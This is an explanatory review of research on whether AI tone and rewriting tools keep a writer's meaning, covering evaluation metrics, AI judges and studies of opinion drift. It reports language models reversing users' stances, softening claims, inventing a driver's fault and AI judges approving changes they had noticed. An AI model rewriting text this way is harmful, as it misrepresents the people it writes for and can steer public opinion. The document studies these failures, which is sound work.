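| Facts stated | Could the figures arrive on Friday without the team missing the filing? | No | Yes, as far as the reader knows |
| Commitment | If the team made the filing anyway, would the manager have been wrong? | Yes | No, because the manager made no claim about it |
| Force | Would sending the figures on Friday satisfy the request? | No | Probably |
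| Stance on the matter | How would the manager answer "Does one day matter?" | "Yes, a lot" | "Not really" |
| Attitude to the reader | How do the two people seem to get on? | Close enough to be blunt, or on bad terms | Friendly, and careful not to impose |

The manager wanted a different attitude to the reader, but the rewrite changed every layer. Most of the damage came from deleting the mention of the filing, which removed a fact, the manager's commitment to that fact, and the reason to think Thursday mattered. Adding "Whenever you get a chance" then removed most of the message's remaining force.

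The layers can also change separately. The rewrite "I need the figures by Thursday or we may miss the filing" mainly weakens the commitment. "Could you send me the figures by Thursday, please? Otherwise we miss the filing" is more courteous than the original but keeps the same deadline.

### Is tone only packaging?

That last version seems to support the view that a competent editor can change a text's tone without changing its meaning. Research on style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its content, largely started from this assumption. In *Politeness Transfer*, Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) cited earlier work that treated politeness as a style separable from content. Their example compares "send me the data" with "could you please send me the data". Both request the same data, and few employees would treat either as optional.

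On the opposing view, tone is part of what the writer means. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, cite Eduard Hovy's 1987 argument that people vary their style to convey more than the literal meaning of their words. If so, changing the style changes what the text conveys. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives an example of politeness transfer in which "You are wrong" becomes "I think you might be mistaken". Taken literally, the polite version allows that the reader may be right, which the original ruled out.

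Some experimental evidence also supports this view. *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (2023) reports a trade-off between matching the target style and preserving the content when tuning a system. The paper describes this as consistent with the idea that style and content can't be completely separated. But a measure that mistakes changes of style for changes of content would produce the same trade-off, so the result could partly reflect the measure.

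The packaging view, which treats tone as separate from meaning, is right about many edits. Changing "Gotta see both sides of the story" to "You have to consider both sides of the story" alters the formality and little else. But the view fails for wording that affects both tone and meaning, as hedges do. It also leaves out the writer's attitude to the reader, which someone who presses "Friendly" wants to change.

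So a fair test is whether the rewrite changed anything the writer didn't ask to change. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) similarly defines content preservation as keeping everything the same except what the requested shift in style accounts for. The definition is sound but hard to apply to a button with a one-word label, because "Friendly" doesn't tell us whether the writer would accept a softer deadline.

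### Why softened wording is ambiguous

In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that whether a hedge sounds like tact or doubt depends partly on the news it softens. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so "possibly" should have implied a similar probability for both.

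For each condition, participants rated how well ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They also chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" because he or she wasn't sure or wanted to break the news tactfully. Only 17.4% chose tact for insomnia, but 60% chose it for deafness. The table gives the average of the probabilities participants rated as the best match.

| Condition | Participants who thought the doctor was unsure | Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | All participants |
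|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Overall, participants judged "possible" deafness more likely than "possible" insomnia. But those who interpreted the word in the same way gave similar estimates for both conditions, so the gap comes almost entirely from a difference in how many people interpreted "possible" as tact. If only 17.4% had interpreted it as tact in the news about deafness, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 58%, slightly below the average for insomnia. The 295 participants who interpreted it as doubt both times gave practically identical estimates for the two conditions.

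Bonnefon and Villejoubert concluded that hearing tact leads people to infer a higher probability. But they didn't assign participants to either explanation, so they can't rule out the reverse. Some people may have first decided that the doctor thought deafness was likely, then concluded that "possibly" was a kindness. The researchers also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, which made the pattern clearer than it would be in the general population.

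In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) later found a similar ambiguity in the word "some". They asked 53 students to imagine a member of their poetry or cooking club telling them what the club thought of their work. 83% of the students took "some people loved" it to mean that not everyone did, but only 58% took "some people hated" it to mean that not everyone did.

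In their next experiment, 120 students were again more willing to read "some people hated" the chilli or the trip as possibly meaning "everyone", but only if the listener had cooked the meal or organised the trip. When somebody else was responsible, the difference was small and not statistically significant. This supports the politeness explanation, since the speaker had no reason to spare a stranger's feelings.

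A tone rewrite can create this ambiguity where the original had none. Suppose a reviewer writes "Your second table is wrong" and an assistant changes it to "There may be a problem with your second table." An author who reads "may" as politeness will understand that the reviewer thinks the table is wrong. An author who reads it as doubt may glance at the table, see nothing odd and move on. Comparing the two texts can't show whether the rewrite will weaken the reviewer's claim for a particular reader.

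The French results also suggest that readers are less likely to take a hedge as tact when the news is mild. If that applies to messages at work, a polite "may" about a small error is more likely to be read as real doubt than the same word about a disaster. According to *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review of this research, such confusion can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous when a crew is handling an in-flight emergency or a patient is choosing a treatment.

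### Counting shared words

Developers who need to check thousands of rewrites can't question a panel of readers about each one, so they use automatic scores. The simplest scores count shared words. One version divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, which gives a result between 0 and 1. These are the scores for three rewrites of the manager's original message:

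| Rewrite | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|
| I need the figures by Tuesday or we miss the filing. | 0.82 |
| Could you send me the figures by Thursday, please? Otherwise we miss the filing. | 0.44 |
| Whenever you get a chance, could you share the figures? Thursday would be wonderful. | 0.15 |

The courteous version with the deadline correctly scores higher than the vague one, but the version with the wrong day scores far higher than both. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, compares sequences of words as well as single words. It has the same weakness, because changing one crucial word leaves most sequences intact.

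In 2018, style transfer gained a standard test, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC). Rao and Tetreault paid online workers to rewrite informal sentences from a question-and-answer site in formal English, and collected about 110,000 pairs. Some pairs show how much meaning people will give up to sound formal. One worker changed "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" to "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program." In the rewrite, the writer has still seen the programme and approves of it, but no longer sounds delighted, and "I believe" makes the approval more tentative.

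Other workers then rated how well the rewrites kept the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "roughly equivalent" and 6 meant "completely equivalent". In the corpus's entertainment and music section, the human rewrites averaged 4.57. A program that followed simple rules, such as fixing capital letters and writing out contractions, averaged 4.85, mostly because it changed little. A tool designed only to maximize this rating would hardly rewrite anything.

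Rao and Tetreault also compared people's ratings of meaning with scores from a neural network trained to judge sentence similarity. The correlation was 0.33 for sentences about entertainment and 0.30 for sentences about relationships, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They warned that automatic scores needed much more work. The corpus was still in use in 2025, when *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* used it to test modern language models.

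Madaan and colleagues extended style transfer from formality to politeness, using 1.39 million sentences from the emails of Enron, an American energy company. They covered only politeness as North American English speakers understand it in formal settings. Their system marked places in a sentence where a polite phrase could go, then filled them. Its BLEU score against the original sentences was 70.4, compared with 11.8 for the best earlier system. Ten human judges also rated it higher for keeping content, with an average of 3.6 out of 5 against 2.9.

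Madaan and colleagues also showed that a trivial method can score well on these measures. In a separate task, systems had to reverse the opinion in a restaurant review. The researchers added "but overall it sucked" or "but overall it was perfect" to the end of each review. A classifier labeled 91.3% of the results as having the required opinion, and the BLEU score was 61.4. Both scores were higher than those of the researchers' own system, although each review now contradicted itself.

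Their examples of successful politeness transfer also contain changes of meaning. Their system changed "yes, go ahead and remove it" to "yes, we can go ahead and remove it". They present the added "we" as a courteous way to share the burden, but it turns an instruction to the reader into a statement that leaves open who will do the removing. Word overlap barely reflects this change because the rewrite keeps every word of the original. In another example, meant to show an added apology, the system also changed a promise to try "this wkend" into a promise about "this wk".

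### Comparing texts as lists of numbers

Sentence embeddings reduce the dependence on exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers and learns to give similar lists to texts with similar content, so that "film" and "movie" end up close together. Each list defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows, a and b, point the same way:

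cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives a · b. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. The result combines subject, wording, style and facts in one number, so it can't show which of them differs.

Under the formula, a wrong fact can therefore matter less than a new style, and Adeola (2026) found an extreme case in *Focus On Facts*. Each of the 8,327 test items contained an original passage, a copy with one altered fact, and a rewrite in a different style that was supposed to keep every fact. In one item, the altered copy changed a magnesium surface to beryllium. A small embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, and the rewrites 0.83. It rated the altered copy as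 more similar to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases.

Length explains some of this result. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals only 116, and the model gave lower scores to longer rewrites. A short, polite version of an email would probably do better. Still, training the model specifically to put facts ahead of style raised its success rate only from 0.42% to 29.37%. Adeola tested just one model and didn't have people check whether the rewrites kept the facts.

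Even so, researchers still treat high similarity as evidence that meaning has survived. ConvoDrift, a data set released in October 2026, contains 15,727 conversations that Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026), in *CONVODRIFT*, generated with a language model. In each one, a user asks for a text such as an email, a tweet or a greeting, and then for five revisions, some of which change the tone. In a sample of these conversations, the average cosine similarity was 0.899 between consecutive versions, 0.890 between later versions and the first draft, and 0.852 between the last version and the first. The researchers concluded that the tone had changed while the meaning had largely stayed the same.

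Some revisions were much less similar to their first drafts than these averages suggest, with the lowest similarity at 0.24. Even a high score wouldn't show that a revision kept the writer's meaning. In the paper's sample conversation, the first draft of a tweet about recovery includes the words "Embrace the process and honor your progress." The more formal revision replaces this encouragement with a general remark that recovery is gradual and good for resilience. A similarity score would probably not fall much, because both versions are on the same subject and largely agree about it.

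Three people also reviewed part of the data set on seven criteria, including fluency, coherence and how well the replies followed the user's instructions. They agreed closely, but none of the criteria covered whether the meaning had stayed the same, so the similarity score is the only evidence that it did.

An average of 0.90 is also hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts would score. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) calculated such a baseline for its own measure of content preservation by pairing sentences at random. Random pairs of paper and news titles scored 0.609, and random pairs of product reviews scored 0.863. These scores aren't directly comparable with ConvoDrift's, which uses a different measure. But an embedding model might also give two unrelated business emails a fairly high similarity score because both are full of greetings, dates and thanks. The same caution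 applies to the similarity score in a study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English discussed later.

Similarity scores are still used partly because they seemed to match human judgements. Pauli and colleagues compared eight measures of content preservation and noted that similarity scores had correlated reasonably well with human judgements in earlier tests, even though such scores can't distinguish a change of style from a change of content. They then built a test set to separate the two, and concluded that a good measure has to take the requested change of style into account. The earlier correlation was probably due to older systems often dropping or garbling part of a sentence, which almost any score can detect, whereas a fluent rewrite that turns "may" into "will" is much harder to catch.

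### Testing what follows from what

Entailment models come closer to the test for facts. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A person in an orange shirt is reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but not the reverse, because the shorter sentence leaves out the shirt. A model trained on many labelled pairs can estimate whether one text entails another. Running it in both directions should detect information that a rewrite added or dropped.

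Babakov, Dale and colleagues used a two-way score of this kind in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023). In their earlier tests on formality rewrites, its correlation with human judgements was between 0.62 and 0.77, about twice that of the measure Rao and Tetreault tried. They applied the score to dialogues with automated assistants, where losing a detail could send a pizza to the wrong address. They therefore also checked whether each rewrite kept the necessary names, places and times, known as "slots". They multiplied the scores for content and slots by scores for style and fluency, so a method had to do well on all four.

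This multiplication mattered because copying the original sentence unchanged scored 0.90 for content and 1.00 for slots, and no real rewriting method scored higher for content. Copying ranked last only because its style score was 0.03.

A rewrite can keep details such as dates and places but change whether a sentence makes a request, states a fact or gives an order. One system turned "I would like to leave tomorrow from Atlanta" into "I'm leaving tomorrow from Atlanta." The new sentence keeps the day and city, but a traveller's request for help with a booking now sounds like news of a trip already arranged. Another system changed a statement into an order by rewriting "Your destination will be at Sacramento Valley Station" as "go to Sacramento Valley Station!"

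Entailment has a more basic problem with force, because it concerns what is true, and a request isn't true or false. An entailment model has no natural way to represent the difference between a deadline and a hope when both appear in questions. It is better suited to commitment in statements, because "the shipment will be late" implies "the shipment may be late", but not the reverse. Whether a given model detects this difference depends on whether it was trained to treat such small words as important.

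### Asking people, and asking AI judges

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, although *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) describes these ratings as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce on a large scale. The ratings also depend heavily on the question. If researchers ask only how similar two texts are in meaning, one rater may penalise lost enthusiasm while another ignores it. Separate questions about facts, commitment and force would at least show what the raters disagree about. Researchers can also ask what readers infer about the sender, such as how angry or worried they are, but this measures something different from the similarity of two texts.

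Readers can disagree even on a narrow question, such as which of two texts expresses more certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people this about pairs of texts, an original and a language model's version, without identifying which was which. Agreement among the 129 people whose answers they kept was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

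Some of that disagreement was probably carelessness, but the experiment with "possibly" suggests that some of it reflected real differences in interpretation. If half of readers take a hedge as tact and half take it as doubt, an average rating describes neither group. For a tone rewrite, a more useful measure would be the share of readers for whom it changed how sure the writer seemed.

Because large panels are expensive, Belem and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge the pairs instead. They had it compare each pair twice, reversing the order the second time to cancel out any preference for a text's position, and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. The model's judgements correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual rater. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a single rater on this question, though it could still easily misjudge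 any particular message.

Belem and colleagues asked the model specifically about certainty. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested AI judges on the broader question of whether a rewrite preserves the meaning.

### Can a rewrite hide a change from the judge?

Kaliutau started with 80 short English passages and planted one change of commitment in each. Forty changes concerned modal words such as "may", 29 concerned frequency or quantity, and 11 concerned precision. For example, "some streams" became "all streams". Four language models then judged each passage under three conditions:

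- **Single edit:** the altered passage was otherwise identical to the original.
- **Full rewrite:** another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence but kept that sentence word for word.
- **Full rewrite with a checklist:** the passages were the same as in the full rewrite, but the instructions told the judge to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causes.

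The judges always saw the original for comparison, and they should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how often they approved one.

| Judge | Single edit | Full rewrite | Full rewrite with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
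| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Some verdicts were missing, so Kaliutau calculated each effect only from passages that a judge had assessed under both conditions being compared. Rewording the surrounding text raised false approvals by 23 (GLM) to 60 (DeepSeek) percentage points. The checklist then cut them by 24 (GLM) to 76 (DeepSeek) points. No passage moved in the opposite direction in any comparison, and the missing verdicts couldn't have reversed any of the effects.

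One of DeepSeek's explanations shows that a judge can identify a change and still approve it. The original passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered one said "always". When this was the only edit, DeepSeek rejected it because it changed the claim. It approved the full rewrite, calling the same edit a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that didn't affect the overall meaning. When given the checklist, it rejected the full rewrite and cited the change of frequency. So at least in this case, the model could tell the words apart but varied in how much importance it gave to the difference.

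The experiment has several limitations. A single annotator chose the passages and the edits, and one model, Gemma, wrote all the rewrites. A reviewer who couldn't see the verdicts examined 24 rewrites, and 20 seemed to contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. This makes the false approvals look worse, since the judges were often overlooking more than one change. It also makes the benefit of the checklist harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for one of the extra changes and missed the planted one.

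It is also unclear how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. To check that the judges weren't rejecting everything, Kaliutau included versions that differed from the original only in a heading. The judges accepted nearly all of them, though GLM accepted only 69 of 77 when using the checklist. None of these control versions was a faithful rewrite of a whole passage, which is what a tone assistant is supposed to produce. A judge that rejected every thorough rewrite would therefore score very well in the last column of the table, even though it would be useless in an email program.

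Five of the eight planned comparisons also did not meet standards that Kaliutau had set in advance, mainly because too many verdicts were missing. All four judges were relatively light models, and stronger ones might make fewer mistakes. The test used planted changes, so it measures how well judges catch them, not how often real assistants make them.

The passages were also explanatory prose, without deadlines or requests for favours. If applied to the manager's message, Kaliutau's checklist should catch the missing filing, because it includes a question about dropped claims. But it has no question about whether a demand has become a hope, so a rewrite could mention the filing, make Thursday sound optional and still pass.

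## Do rewrites keep the writer's claims and stance?

Kaliutau planted changes of meaning for AI judges to find. Other researchers have looked for changes that language models make on their own when asked to help with an essay or a social media post. They found many, including reversed opinions, though the number depends heavily on the request. Most of the requests were to revise, improve or rephrase a text, not to make it more polite, so a request for courtesy might change more or fewer claims than these studies suggest. None of the studies compared cultures.

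### Writing an essay with an assistant

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with a chat assistant, GPT-4o-mini, which participants could use however they liked. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay's stance as for, against or neutral.

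Of the 55 people with the assistant, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays among them was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote without AI (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

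Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without the assistant, but those who had it chose how much to use it. This weakens the claim that AI made the essays neutral, because people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to hand the work over. Suppose 40% of people in both groups had no firm opinion and would have written a neutral essay anyway. That would be 18 of the 45 people without AI and 22 of the 55 with it. If 18 of those 22 became heavy users, 67% of heavy users' essays would be neutral. This is a relative increase of 67% over the 40% in the group without AI, even though the assistant hadn't changed anyone's position.

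Comparing all 55 people with all 45 would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any real effect. It would also help to know the participants' views on money and happiness before they wrote, but the questionnaire they filled in beforehand covered their attitudes to AI and their writing habits instead. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-generated essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but they didn't measure those opinions.

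One heavy user's conversation shows how hard it is to tell whether a participant already held a neutral position or got it from the assistant. The participant asked for ideas, and the assistant offered ten, including the argument that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The participant then asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that it can't bring true happiness by itself.

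The same uncertainty affects a third part of the research, on about 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, Abdulhai and colleagues compared a review written by a person with one that detection software attributed to a language model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. The 0.3-point gap is much smaller than the "full point" mentioned in the study's abstract. The AI-written reviews also listed unclear writing as a weakness less than half as often. Both sets of reviews covered the same papers, so the papers' quality can't explain the differences. But reviewers who have AI write their reviews may already be more lenient or more hurried than their colleagues.

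### Revising a finished draft

A tone rewrite starts from something the writer has already written, and so did the team's other experiment. It used 86 university students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's feedback on a first draft and then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three commercial models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. They made five kinds of request:

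| Name of the request | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Finish the essay, treating the draft as its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Develop the draft's ideas in more detail and depth |

Even a supposedly light grammar edit can change a writer's argument. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't yet make up for their drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku made three changes to this argument, none of which corrected any grammar. It deleted "perhaps", which made a tentative conclusion firm. It also reversed the comparison to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to adopt the cars and contradicts the conclusion that follows. Finally, it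 added that America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently", as though the student objected only to the timing.

To see how typical such changes were, the researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay's embedding. The students' revisions moved it a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved it further and mostly in the same direction. But embeddings mix style with content, so these distances can't show how many claims changed.

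The distances also depended on whether the model received the expert's feedback. With one embedding model, grammar edits made without the feedback shifted the text by only 0.010 to 0.013. With it, the shift rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The experts had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, which gave the models reason to change more than the grammar. The main analysis included the feedback in every request, so Claude Haiku probably had it when it deleted "perhaps".

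The paper also reports large changes under "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these edits asked the model to rewrite the essay. With another embedding model, and without feedback, GPT-5-mini's shift was 0.051 for grammar edits and 0.240 for "minimal" ones, nearly five times as large. Claude Haiku, with feedback, replaced more of the students' vocabulary under the "minimal" request than under the general one. Pronouns became 31% to 56% less common in the "minimal" versions, which suggests that the edits removed many of the students' references to themselves. So the result is weak evidence about how models respond to requests for restraint. It does show that a prompt's exact wording can matter a lot, and someone who presses a "Professional" button never sees that wording.

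One of the sample essays shows how the request affected a writer's stance. The student begins with a car crash that injured a roommate's friends, then weighs the arguments for and against self-driving cars. GPT-5-mini produced the last five versions in this table:

| Version | Position on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's draft | Wary of them and wouldn't buy one |
| Student's own revision | Society shouldn't popularise them; still wary and wouldn't buy one |
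| Grammar | Wary of them and wouldn't buy one |
| "Minimal" | Wary of them and wouldn't buy one |
| General | Supports developing and carefully integrating them; still wary and wouldn't buy one now |
| Completion | Supports developing them and deploying them under regulation; wouldn't buy one until they are reliable |
| Expansion | Supports carefully regulated deployment; wouldn't buy one until safeguards are in place |

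The grammar and "minimal" requests preserved the student's position, while the other three changed it from reluctant scepticism to cautious support. The student's own revision also changed the position, but in the opposite direction. A student's second draft shows what they wanted to say after receiving feedback, which may not be what they meant the first time, so it is a poor benchmark for whether a rewrite kept the first draft's meaning.

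Even the grammar edit weakened some of the student's claims and strengthened others. The student wrote that self-driving cars "would be electric", which the edit made conditional ("if self-driving cars are electric"). The student also wrote that such a car "does not eliminate" the likelihood of an accident, which the edit changed to the stronger claim that these cars "cannot eliminate" the possibility.

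The general edit also invented a fact. The student described a windy, slippery road and never said that the driver had done anything wrong, but GPT-5-mini listed "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention among the causes of the crash. In a message about real people, that addition would accuse the driver of being partly at fault.

### Posts on contested topics

These examples show that a rewrite can reverse a writer's argument, but not how often. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured this for short texts on 13 contested topics. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. In one task, the models turned arguments into social media posts. In the other, they improved existing tweets, following requests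 such as "Write a more polished version of the following post". The instructions for both tasks included "keeping the user's voice and meaning". Improving tweets is the closest task to a tone rewrite in any of these studies.

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0, against, to 1, in favour. The scores came from a group of five classifiers, which compared a text's embedding with those of human-written texts on each side. The bias of a rewrite is the difference between the two scores:

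β = y − x

In one tweet, a feminist wrote, "I guess wanting and trying to make this world a better place" makes "me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned this bitter joke into a proud statement that being an advocate for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The rewrite kept the writer's stance but no longer sounded hurt. The score rose from 0.704 for the original to 0.965 for the rewrite, a bias of 0.261.

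When Gemma 3 12B rewrote tweets to improve them, its average bias was statistically significant on all six topics. It moved posts towards "against" on atheism and towards "in favour" on the other five. The other models showed similar patterns, with a few exceptions.

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewrites that reversed the writer's stance, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view. They reported them separately. The table shows how often these reversals occurred for Gemma and for GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

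| Topic of the tweet | GPT-5.6-luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6-luna: in favour → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Abortion | 5.6% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.3% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
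| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.6-luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but it still appeared to reverse almost one in five of those against feminism. The models' reversals didn't always make a post more favourable to its topic. When GPT-5.6-luna turned arguments into posts, 11.2% of those in favour of the death penalty became posts against it, while only 1.6% went the other way. For gun control, 20.8% of the arguments against became posts in favour, and fewer than 1% went the other way.

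The institutions' announcements put the result more strongly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, wrote that the models "consistently changed the direction" of posts, and the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* repeats the phrase. But when GPT-5.6-luna improved tweets, more than 80% of the posts on each side of every topic stayed on that side. On most topics, though, both the small shifts and the reversals tended to go toward the same side.

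Some rewrites clearly reversed the writer's stance. One tweet mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally, and its rewrite described new research on thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". Llama 3.1 8B changed a tweet containing "#AbortionIsMurder" into one containing "#ProChoice".

Others may be measurement errors. The classifiers agreed with human labels on 86.6% of the original tweets overall and 81.6% of those about feminism, and no humans rated the rewrites. If posts against feminism tend to be more hostile than posts in favour, a classifier could rate a rewrite as more favourable when only the hostility had been removed. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the biases moved in the expected directions. The scores therefore respond to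 real political slant, but tone could also affect them.

A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on every topic and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions it expressed and the biases it introduced. Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote favourably about it when asked directly but tended to make other people's posts about it less favourable.

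### When many people use the same editor

A small bias matters more if it affects thousands of people who read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the opinions they see from others. In the simplest version, an AI edits every post, everyone is equally stubborn, and each person gives out as much influence in total as they receive. The long-run change in the average opinion is then:

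change = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

B is the average bias of a single round of editing, and λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view. The edited opinion is a straight-line function of the writer's opinion with slope m, so a lower m means that the AI pulls opinions more strongly towards a fixed point. If λ is 0.3, m is 0.8 and B is 0.05, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so an initial bias of 0.05 becomes a lasting change of 0.08. The change grows because people adopt some of the bias they read, and the AI then edits their next posts too.

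The researchers also ran simulations on real social networks, using the biases they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, the change in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. But the simulations assumed that these users accepted every edit and that people's opinions changed according to a formula. Real users might reject an edit that misrepresents them, at least when they notice.

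The company that deploys a model can also introduce a bias through the instructions it gives the model. In a separate test, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant after they removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Tone buttons also rely on instructions that users don't see, though this test covered explanations rather than rewrites.

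### Calmer posts and more emotional essays

A rewrite can keep a writer's position but change how strongly they seem to feel about it. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions that language models had rephrased. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral. This happened with every model and prompt the team tried, including prompts that told the model to preserve the sentiment. Amazon product reviews showed a similar effect.

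The team then repeated earlier research on public feeling about climate change, using the rephrased tweets, and got noticeably different results. They proposed correcting for this by estimating the original sentiment from the rephrased text, or by training models further to preserve it better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a related tendency in four models that continued or answered climate posts from Twitter and Reddit. The models weakened negative emotion and tended toward a neutral, rational style. However, they were asked to write new text, not to preserve anyone's message.

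Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When making general revisions to the student essays, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%.

The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a standard list associates with emotions, which doesn't show how intense the words are. A sentiment score estimates how positive or negative a text is overall, so praise and criticism can offset each other. Suppose an assistant changes "I hate this plan" to "I appreciate the team's enthusiasm, but I have serious concerns about the risks." The new version has more words associated with emotions, both positive and negative, but it is much calmer.

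The starting texts may also matter. Many tweets are heated, while a student essay about self-driving cars is usually fairly dry. If models pull both towards the same moderately expressive style, tweets will lose feeling and essays will gain some. Applying both measures to the same set of rewrites would test this explanation. If it is right, an assistant could tone down an angry complaint and add enthusiasm to a routine update.

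## Can the reader still tell how angry, urgent or distressed the writer is?

Toning down an angry complaint does little harm if the reader can still see that the writer is angry. People rely on signs of anger to decide which customer to call back first, or whether a colleague needs an apology. Most studies so far have compared texts with each other, so they couldn't show what a reader would miss. Chen and Chen's MEZZO test compares what a reader infers about the writer before and after the text is polished.

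### The sender, the rewriter and the reader

Chen and Chen treat polishing as a communication channel. A sender in some state, such as mild irritation or fury, writes a message, and a language model rewrites it. The reader sees only the rewrite and estimates the sender's state from it. If the reader can still tell furious senders from mildly irritated ones, the channel has conveyed that information.

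The test used 33,841 English messages from existing research collections, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. The collections came with human ratings of six social signals: toxicity (hostile or abusive language), politeness, emotional intensity, distress, empathy and irony. Four small models that anyone can download rewrote the messages. The main instruction was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

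The readers were also software. For each signal, Chen and Chen trained a model on original messages to predict the human ratings. They then measured how much of its accuracy survived polishing:

retention = (correlation with the ratings, reading polished messages) / (correlation with the ratings, reading originals)

For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 with the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, so retention was 42% (0.345 / 0.830). The table compares Llama with Qwen3-14B, the gentlest of the four models. It also includes a control in which software translated each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.

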